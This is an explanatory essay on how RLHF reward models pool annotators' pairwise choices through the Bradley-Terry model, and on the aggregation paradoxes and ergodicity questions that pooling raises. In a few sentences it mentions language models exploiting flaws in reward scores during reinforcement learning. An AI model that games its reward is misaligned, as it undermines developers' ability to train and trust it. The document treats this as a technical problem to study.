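# When models fit to pooled human preferences describe no actual individual

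## How a reward model is fitted to many people's choices

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent and fairly knowledgeable, but not helpful or safe, since much of the text is neither. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a reward model, which scores an AI's answers and is fitted so that higher scores predict human approval. The people who supply the judgements, called annotators, are mostly paid contractors and generally not the future users of the finished system.

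*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Annotators rank possible answers. Developers then combine the rankings wherever several annotators judged the same answer, fit a reward model to the result, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. In practice, fitting the reward model often combines the rankings without a separate step.

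### What the annotators do

Annotators usually compare answers instead of grading them. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. That question has no factual answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. Comparisons also seem easier to make consistently than absolute scores, which was the main reason Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For each pair, they picked a clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, taking three to five seconds on average.

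For language models, people compared written answers instead of clips. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so there was no second opinion to combine with the first.

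Carelessness does not explain all the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), a paper on an earlier project of the same type, reported significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the reward of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The chance that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

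$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing $A$, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

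Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If the dataset holds $n$ comparisons, and in comparison $i$ the annotator preferred answer $y^w_i$ to answer $y^l_i$, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y^w_i) - r(x_i, y^l_i)\big)$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and 60 choose $A$. If $d$ is the reward difference, the log-likelihood is $60 \log \sigma(d) + 40 \log \sigma(-d)$. Setting its slope to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, so $d = \log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. For a single pair, the fit converts the observed share of votes into a reward difference. A real reward model is a neural network that scores millions of possible answers with shared parameters. Its training data may include only one vote on a given pair, so it has to infer the share from votes on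 similar pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends the Bradley-Terry model because it is simple to fit, but warns that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

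Once fitted, the reward model takes the annotators' place. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Developers add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, because a language model that chases an imperfect score without restraint tends to find the score's weak spots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

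$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Take the pair with a reward difference of 0.41, and suppose the starting model gave $A$ and $B$ equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives $A$ in 60% of the cases where it gives one of the two, the same as the annotators' votes. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives $A$ in 98% of them. How far a modest lead in the votes carries over into behaviour therefore depends on a setting that the developer picks.

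Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that it still amounts to fitting the same Bradley-Terry model, with the rewards expressed through the language model's own probabilities.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives the pairwise Bradley-Terry fit as the standard recipe, with labels from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. Anthropic pays workers for preference selection, among other tasks, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents. Developers also train models towards goals other than matching human choices. Anthropic describes the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming at values set out in a written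 constitution.

### A likelihood without people in it

The subscript $i$ in the log-likelihood counts comparisons. Nothing in the formula counts people. A version that kept track of them would give each annotator $u$ a reward function $r_u$ and add up the terms person by person:

$$\ell(r_1, r_2, \dots) = \sum_{u} \sum_{i \in D_u} \log \sigma\big(r_u(x_i, y^w_i) - r_u(x_i, y^l_i)\big)$$

where $D_u$ is the set of comparisons that annotator $u$ made. The pooled model, meaning one model fitted to everyone's judgements together, is the special case in which every $r_u$ is the same $r$. Delete the column of annotators' names from the dataset, or shuffle it, and the fitted pooled model stays exactly as it was.

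When two annotators choose differently on the same pair, the pooled model can fit their disagreement only by moving the reward difference closer to zero. It fits one annotator who picks $A$ on Monday and $B$ on Thursday in the same way. The model therefore treats both between-person variation (differences among people measured at the same time) and within-person variation (differences in one person from one occasion to another) as randomness around a single reward difference.

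The literature tends to describe that randomness as one person's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the Bradley-Terry model as a description of how a single, possibly unreliable, annotator answers. Christiano and colleagues described their method in terms of one "human overseer" and assumed a 10% chance that this person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice. Yet several contractors could label a single training run. When their Atari agents learned less from human labels than from synthetic ones, Christiano and colleagues gave human error and inconsistency between contractors as two possible causes, which the formula cannot distinguish.

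Liu and colleagues state that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many evaluators therefore yields a single score that reflects a rule for aggregating them, rather than a neutral "human preference". Some variants give each annotator a parameter. In the versions that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares, a number $\gamma_u$ multiplies the reward difference, so a careless annotator with a small $\gamma_u$ chooses almost at random and counts for less. This parameter models reliability more than taste, because annotators with a positive $\gamma_u$ all lean towards the same answer and differ only in how strongly.

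Treating disagreement as noise can be reasonable. Coyne points out that designers sometimes use annotators to apply the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for. The target is then a single, fairly uniform set of preferences, and an annotator who departs from it has made something like a mistake. Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example, since OpenAI screened its contractors partly by how well they agreed with the researchers.

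### Thurstone's single observer

In 1927, before machine learning existed, the University of Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone founded this way of measuring preferences, and in the same work he extended it from one person to many.

Thurstone began with a person who is not consistent. Show someone the same two handwriting specimens on different days, and they will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. He explained this by supposing that each specimen makes a slightly different impression each time, with the impressions spread around a typical value. The observer prefers whichever specimen happens to make the better impression at that moment. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) puts this into an equation:

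$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical values of the two specimens, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of their impressions (numbers, not the logistic curve). The correlation between the impressions in a single judgement is $\rho$, and $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion of choices of the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. If the observer picks the first specimen 60% of the time, $x_{12}$ is about 0.25.

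In Case I, the basic form of Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, all the judgements come from one observer, who compares each pair often enough to produce a proportion. Thurstone defines the scale as whatever spacing makes that observer's impressions normally distributed, so normality is not an extra assumption here.

Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each member judges each pair once. The proportion is now of people, and Thurstone acknowledges that the normal curve has become a real assumption. He thinks it probably holds for judgements of weight. He calls extending it to handwriting or English composition "not so certain", but does so anyway for practical purposes. He justifies this in one sentence, without a derivation or, at that point, any data. He writes that normality is "a safe assumption if the group is not split in some curious way", for example by "prejudices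 for or against particular elements of the specimen".

The condition is also weaker than it may look, because it concerns only the shape of the spread across the group, not how any member would behave if asked again. If every member has a fixed opinion of each specimen, and those opinions form a normal curve across the group, Case II still holds exactly. The spread $\sigma$, which in Case I measured how much one person fluctuates, now measures how much people differ.

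For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, Thurstone had 266 students go through all 171 pairings of 19 offences and underline the more serious one in each. He derived his equations by imagining one student working through the list again and again, but conceded that his data held one set of judgements from each of 266 people, and called this "a weak point in the argument". In defence he showed that the fitted scale reproduced the observed proportions fairly well. It predicted, for instance, that 83% of the students would judge seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did, though other pairs were off by as much as 8 or 9 points. This is decent evidence that the scale summarises the group, but it cannot show that any one student's judgements fluctuated as the derivation assumed, because no student judged the same pair twice.

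The Bradley-Terry model is closely related to Case V, the simplest version of Thurstone's model, in which all the spreads are equal. Replacing Case V's normal curve with a logistic one makes the two models nearly identical. A dataset with one vote per annotator per pair is Case II data.

### Two readings of "60% prefer A"

Two very different groups can each give 60% of their choices to answer $A$ and 40% to answer $B$. Each person might choose $A$ 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose $A$ while the rest always choose $B$.

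| | Everybody wavers | Nobody wavers |
|---|---|---|
| One person's chance of choosing $A$ | 60%, for every person | 100% for six people in ten, 0% for the other four |
| One person's own reward difference | 0.41 | Very large, in favour of $A$ for six in ten and of $B$ for four in ten |
| Share of pooled choices going to $A$ | 60% | 60% |
| Reward difference in the pooled model | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chance that two different people agree | 52% | 52% |

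The last row matters because developers usually report agreement between annotators, which is the same in both cases. If every pair in the InstructGPT data had been equally contested, agreement of 73% would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16 on each. That split could come from people who each choose the less popular answer about one time in six, or from a consistent minority of about one person in six. A mixture is also possible. If half the group chose $A$ 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the total would again be 60%. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish such groups, although repeated choices by the same annotator can.

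The pooled reward difference of 0.41 is correct for each person in the group if they all waver between the two responses in the same proportion. If nobody wavers, it still summarizes the vote correctly, but no one in the group has that preference. Psychologists use the term ergodicity for the property that lets statistics across people stand in for those of one person over time, and they have spent decades checking where it holds. For reward models, it is still mostly an open question whether a single score fitted to many people's choices describes the preferences of any of them, and for which purposes it needs to.

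## What a pooled model returns when people disagree

A pooled model assigns a single reward difference to each pair of answers, even when people disagree about them. How badly that difference misdescribes those people depends on how their preferences are spread, which answers they compare, and what counts as describing a person.

### Three ways to match a person

A reward model might rank answers in the same order as a person. It might also give the same reward differences between answers, and so predict how often the person chooses one over another. Where rewards depend on features such as length and accuracy, it might make the same trade-offs, for instance if the reward for one more correct fact offsets the penalty for 50 extra words.

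A model can match a person in some respects but not others. Doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change their ranking or their trade-offs, but it raises the probability of a choice they would have made 73% of the time to 88%. Two people with different trade-offs can rank a handful of answers identically and disagree only when a new answer is added.

Whether a pooled model's ranking, reward differences or trade-offs matter depends on how the model is used. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the top-scoring one needs only the ranking. Reinforcement learning also depends on the reward differences. The trade-offs determine the scores of answers that no annotator has judged, which is nearly all of them.

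### A weaker preference than almost anyone's

Suppose Ana has a reward difference of 3 in favour of answer $A$ and Ben has one of −1, for an average of 1. Ana chooses $A$ 95% of the time and Ben 27%. When their choices are pooled, 61% go to $A$, which gives a reward difference of 0.45, less than half the average. The logistic curve levels off towards 0 and 1, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference barely changes how often someone chooses an answer. If Ana's reward difference rose from 3 to 5, she would choose $A$ only 4 percentage points more often.

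Now suppose reward differences follow a normal curve across many people, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. The pooled reward difference is then approximately

$$d_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,s^2}}$$

With $m = 1$ and $s = 2$, the formula gives a pooled reward difference of about 0.65 (the exact value is 0.61). In that group, 31% of people prefer $B$. More than three-quarters have a stronger preference than the pooled one, in either direction, and only about 8% have a reward difference within 0.2 of the pooled value.

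The formula comes from biostatistics. *Models for Longitudinal Data* (Zeger, Liang and Albert, 1988) distinguishes subject-specific models, whose parameters vary from person to person, from population-averaged models, which describe the response of the whole group. In the paper's data on mothers' smoking and children's respiratory disease, a subject-specific effect is the change in one child's odds of illness if the mother smokes. A population-averaged effect compares the odds among smokers' children with the odds among other children. When the subject-specific parameters follow a normal curve, simple formulas convert one effect into the other.

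Epidemiologists use the same conversion to turn an effect within one survey area into a population-averaged effect, as in *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia*. The population-averaged effect is smaller than the effect within one unit whenever the units differ, according to *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, a paper on clinical trials.

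The pooled reward difference correctly predicts how a randomly chosen new person will vote, but it misestimates how strongly people feel. This error grows with $s$, so it varies between answers and can change their ranking. Suppose annotators compare answers $A$ and $C$ only with the same reference answer. Their reward differences for $A$ have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while everyone's reward difference for $C$ is 0.8. Then $A$ has the higher average reward, but the pooled model ranks $C$ first.

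### Reversal and the Borda count

When people's reward differences are skewed, the pooled reward difference can have the opposite sign from their average. For example, if three people have reward differences of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, the average is +0.33, which favours $A$. But they choose $A$ 98%, 18% and 18% of the time, or 45% overall, so the pooled reward difference is about −0.20, which favours $B$.

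Two of the three prefer $B$, so the pooled ranking is easy to defend here. But a reward difference of −0.20 is far weaker than any of the three preferences, and average reward would rank $A$ first. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) makes the general point that single choices from many people reveal whether the average chance of choosing $A$ is above 50%, but the option more likely to be chosen on average can have the lower average reward.

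With more than two answers, the pooled ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. For reward models, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers exactly by Borda count if annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any reward.

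The reason is short. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. At the best fit, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero for every answer $a$, which means

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$, apart from a constant factor. The left-hand side rises as $r(a)$ rises and otherwise has the same form for every answer. So the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. (The published theorem adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists.)

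Siththaranjan and his co-authors treat the annotator's identity as one kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They assume that each person always picks the answer they like more, so strength of preference has no effect. With individual reward differences of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, $A$ gets one vote in three, and the pooled reward difference is −0.69.

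Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Mentioning the grant bothers them only slightly and helps poorer students a great deal. It therefore has the higher average reward, but it loses the vote. Borda counting underweights extreme preferences in general. They don't see this as purely a defect, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

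They also show that pooling ranks answers correctly by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution is not too irregular. A normal distribution with the same spread for every answer qualifies. The comparison of $A$ and $C$ above doesn't meet this condition, because opinions vary about $A$ but not about $C$. In one of their constructions, the pooled model gets some of the order wrong even though most people favour the answer with the higher average reward in every pair.

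A small simulation shows how large the gap can be. Each answer is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its reward is $a$ for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, its reward is $2a$ in half the judgements and 0 in the other half. The average reward is always $a$, so answers near 1 are best on average. But the Borda count drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, because answers from that point upwards lose to nearly everything in half the judgements. The fitted rewards followed the Borda count closely.

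The same paper also reports a test on real data, with the labelling instructions as the hidden context. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. A model fitted only to the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful response higher for about 4% of the prompts, and one fitted only to the helpfulness judgements did so for 52%. A model fitted to both sets did so for 25%, a rate far from that of either single-set model.

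More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that even with infinitely many samples, the fit converges to the Borda ranking instead of average reward. The comparison with voting has limits, though, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless answers, and its answers change during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes this point from earlier work. A Borda count averages over competitors, so it depends on which other answers were in the comparison set.

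### False indifference

Ana ranks three answers $A, B, C$ from best to worst, Ben ranks them $B, C, A$, and Cleo ranks them $C, A, B$. Two of the three people prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$. Every answer wins half of its comparisons, so the pooled model gives all three the same reward. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the votes divide two to one and each person prefers one answer to the other.

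This is the Condorcet paradox, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show what Bradley-Terry rewards cannot represent. To reproduce all three majorities, $A$ would need a higher reward than $B$, $B$ than $C$, and $C$ than $A$, which is impossible. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), a perfect fit exists if and only if each answer can be given a positive score such that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two scores. The odds of $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$ would then multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 8.

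Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This is weaker than it sounds, because a long list can contain one cycle even when the annotators broadly agree about the rest.

In reinforcement learning, equal rewards leave the three answers in whatever proportions the starting model happened to produce.

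### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Annotators often disagree about how long an answer should be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined samples of disagreements from two public datasets and judged that length played a part in 38% of one sample and 44% of the other. In one example, annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

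Suppose Ana's ideal answer has 100 words and Ben's has 500, and each loses reward with the square of the distance from the ideal:

$$r_u(x) = -k\,(x - L_u)^2$$

where $x$ is the length, $L_u$ is person $u$'s ideal length and $k$ sets how much they care. The average of the two curves peaks at 300 words.

When preferences are weak, the pooled model also peaks at 300 words, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, which keeps the pooled reward differences close to the average of Ana's and Ben's. If $k$ is set so that missing the ideal by 200 words lowers the reward by 0.1, Ana picks a 100-word answer over a 500-word one only 60% of the time. The pooled model then scores 300 words about 0.10 above either 100 or 500. Ana and Ben might both accept 300 words as a fair compromise, but neither ranks it first.

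Strong preferences change the result. If each person always chooses the answer closer to their ideal, and the lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 600 words, the Borda count is 0.58 at 100 and 500 words but only 0.50 at 300. A pooled model that can give each length any reward then has two equal peaks, one at each person's ideal. A model restricted to a quadratic curve in length still peaks at 300 words, because its only peak has to lie midway between the two ideals. So whether pooling produces a compromise depends partly on how strongly people feel and partly on which reward functions the model can represent.

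### Contradicting everyone

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a pooled model that can give each answer any reward ranks answers by Borda count. Such a model gives $A$ a higher reward than $B$ whenever everyone prefers $A$ to $B$, because anyone who prefers $B$ to some other answer also prefers $A$ to it, so $A$ has the higher Borda count.

That guarantee no longer holds when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with six answers in which everyone prefers one answer to another, but the best-fitting linear reward ranks those two in the opposite order. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) observes that four answers are enough to construct such a case.

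In an example with four answers, two-thirds of people give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the other third give them weights of −1 and 0. Each person always picks the answer that scores higher under their own weights, and every pair of answers comes up equally often.

| Answer | Features | Reward for two-thirds of people | Reward for one-third of people | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
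| $A$ | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| $B$ | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| $C$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $D$ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers $D$ to $C$, but the pooled model ranks $C$ above $D$. Compared with $C$, answer $D$ has slightly less of the first feature and half that amount more of the second. Most people prefer $D$ because they care three times as much about the second feature as the first, and the rest prefer it because they dislike the first. The pooled weights are about 0.34 and 0.19, so the loss on the first feature outweighs the gain on the second. The average of everyone's weights, 0.33 and 2, would have ranked $D$ above $C$.

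Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on how large the model's weights can grow. The limit comes from disagreement. When people disagree about a pair, a large reward difference in either direction makes somebody's choice very improbable, which greatly increases the loss. Within that limit, fitting prioritizes comparisons that are common or that involve very different answers. $C$ and $D$ are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss. If $D$ were ten times as far from $C$ in the same direction, the fitted model would rank the two correctly.

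The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers any convex loss that increases when a ranking is wrong, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Nasipuri and co-authors later pointed out that one parameter value in the proof is wrong but easy to correct. The theorem assumes a linear model with features fixed in advance, whereas a large reward model usually learns its features during training. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists in more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width of two or more, with suitable limits on the size of their parameters. But their examples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible, with 112 used for a polynomial of degree 10.

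The choice of comparisons also matters. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under further assumptions, a fitted linear reward agrees with unanimous preferences when the differences between compared answers have equal length and point evenly in all directions. They also note that unanimity becomes rare with many raters. The result may therefore matter more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the raters.

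This also happens with rankings from real people. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used data from a study in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward to samples of 500 groups, with each statement represented by 768 numbers. It reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. A linear reward fitted to the same features by a different method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. So a much better linear reward was possible than the one the Bradley-Terry fit produced.

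### When each pair has only one label

To explain why pooled reward models succeed in practice even if they break such basic rules, Xiao and colleagues looked at how developers collect labels.

If three people rank the answers $A, B, C$ and two rank them $B, C, A$, a majority prefers $A$ to each of the other answers. But the pooled model ranks $B$ first, because $B$ has a Borda count of 0.7 and $A$ has 0.6. $B$'s count is higher because all five people prefer $B$ to $C$.

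Xiao and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when exactly one person labels each pair. The winner of each pair then has 100% of the votes, so an answer's Borda count equals the number of pairs it wins, and an answer that wins all its pairs comes first. The assumption is fairly close to practice, since OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons for InstructGPT.

But the winner in such data is not always the majority's favourite. Suppose each pair is labelled by one of the same five people, chosen at random for that pair. $A$, the majority's favourite, wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, while $B$ wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get equal rewards. The theorem guarantees that the fit respects the labels, but one label per pair is a very small sample of the group. A reward model that learns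 from many similar pairs in effect gathers several votes on each kind of choice, which probably brings it back towards the Borda count.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose fitting the model to the majority vote on each pair. If every pair is labeled and the rewards are unrestricted, this method always finds an answer that beats every other by majority vote, when one exists, and it respects unanimous preferences. But votes of 51 to 49 and 100 to 0 produce the same label.

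### How trained reward models score divisive pairs

People disagree often enough for these choices to matter. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets: MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five judged each of about 12,000. Not counting ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of the causes the researchers identified were matters of taste or ambiguous prompts. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers inferred these causes from the examples without asking the annotators again, so we can't tell from these figures whether any annotator would repeat the same choice.

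In theory, a Bradley-Terry fit should give a divisive pair of answers a reward difference near zero. Zhang and colleagues fitted several reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, and found that the reward differences for divisive pairs were similar in size to those for pairs that annotators agreed on, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

The similarity is only partial. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on divisive ones. Where annotators had strong preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreed pairs than to the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

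Majority labels explain part of this, because they remove the dissent before training begins, but they can't explain the results for models trained on every label. For MultiPref, switching from majority labels to all labels lowered a Bradley-Terry model's average confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs people agreed on, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Dissent on some pairs seems to have lowered the model's confidence on all of them. With only a few votes per pair, a neural network has to use other pairs to predict where people will disagree, and these models did not do that well.

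A newer test, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found a similar overall effect. It compared Bradley-Terry models fitted to majority labels with ones fitted to the share of annotators who chose each answer. Training on vote shares produced smaller reward differences, as the flattening formula suggests, but did not make the models consistently more accurate. Among models trained on MultiPref, the majority-label model scored 75.9% and the vote-share model 71.7% on one benchmark, while on another they scored 57.1% and 59.3%. In reinforcement learning, though, the majority-label model's results deteriorated quickly as the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward scores.

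Disagreement about single answers can also cancel out over many answers. MultiPref contains judgements from crowdworkers and screened experts on answers from six language models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts judging the same pair of answers on a five-point scale gave different ratings 50.1% of the time, and that the crowdworkers and the experts differed substantially over individual pairs. Yet both groups' judgements produced the same ranking of the six models. Pooled judgements can therefore be dependable for comparing models across thousands of prompts, even if they are a poor guide to which of two answers a particular person would choose.

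## Ergodicity: when a group pattern holds for each member

A process is ergodic when the statistics of many people at one time equal those of each person over a long time. If 60% of a large group's votes go to answer $A$, the group's choices are ergodic only if every member would choose $A$ 60% of the time in the long run. They are not ergodic if six in ten members always choose $A$.

### From gases to people

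The idea of ergodicity comes from nineteenth-century physics. Physicists could not follow every particle of a gas through time, so they imagined a huge collection of copies of the gas, each in a different state, and averaged over the copies at one instant. That average describes the actual gas only if it equals the gas's own average over a long period. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved a theorem about when the two averages agree.

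The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought ergodicity into psychology with *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), with people taking the place of the copies. "Idiographic" means concerned with single cases. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) recounts that he was objecting to a discipline that mostly measured large samples once or a few times. Psychological theories usually describe processes inside a person, yet Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Toward a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures* that at least 90% of empirical research in psychology looks at relations across people. This focus would be harmless if people were interchangeable. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) compares the members of an ergodic population to particles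 in a gas, which differ only in position and momentum.

Two other lines of work use "ergodicity" in a different sense, which concerns one agent's returns over time rather than differences between people. Ergodicity economics studies whether an average over many possible outcomes predicts what will happen to a single investor's wealth. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, study the same problem for an AI agent's payoffs. They borrow a coin toss from economics that adds 50% to a player's stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but the typical player who stakes everything each time loses about 5% a round. They also describe a delivery robot that can take a short route, with a 1% risk of destruction on each trip, or a slower safe one. The short route earns more per trip on average (about 89 points against 80),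 but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

### Rows and columns

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates the psychologists' version of ergodicity with a spreadsheet that has 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. A survey fills one column, and one person's diary fills one row. In an ergodic process, every row and column has the same average, apart from chance. This is a demanding condition. In the paper's example, if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone in it would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

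Write $y_{it}$ for the entry of person $i$ on occasion $t$. For averages, ergodicity means that

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{jt} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} y_{is} \qquad \text{for every person } i \text{ and occasion } t$$

The same has to hold for variances, covariances, and every other statistic. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions for normally distributed processes. Homogeneity means that every person, or row, follows the same process with the same parameters. Stationarity means that within each row the mean and variance stay constant, there are no cycles, and the link between two occasions depends only on how far apart they are. A stationary process can still fluctuate, and yesterday's value can still influence today's.

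Either condition can fail while the other holds. Over a week, many people's moods vary around a steady level, but that level differs from person to person, so mood is roughly stationary but not homogeneous. Hoekstra (2025), in *Homogeneity*, contrasts this with classical conditioning, in which most people learn to fear a sound that precedes a mild shock. The learning is similar in everyone and therefore roughly homogeneous, but it is not stationary because it is a change over time.

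Homogeneity requires people to have the same averages as well as the same reactions. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a diary study in which a drink reduces everyone's anxiety by the same amount. In a survey on a single evening, the people who drank more are nevertheless more anxious, because people with higher average anxiety also drink more on average. By the same standard, a group whose members hold fixed but different opinions, as Thurstone's Case II allows, is not homogeneous.

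### What a single column mixes together

Suppose a survey measures two things about each person, $u$ and $v$, on one occasion. Each score is the sum of the person's long-run average and that day's deviation from it. A person's deviations average out to zero, so across the whole table they do not covary with anyone's long-run average. That leaves two terms:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(u_{it}, v_{it}) \;=\; \operatorname{Cov}(\bar u_i, \bar v_i) \;+\; \operatorname{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Cov}_i(u, v)\big]$$

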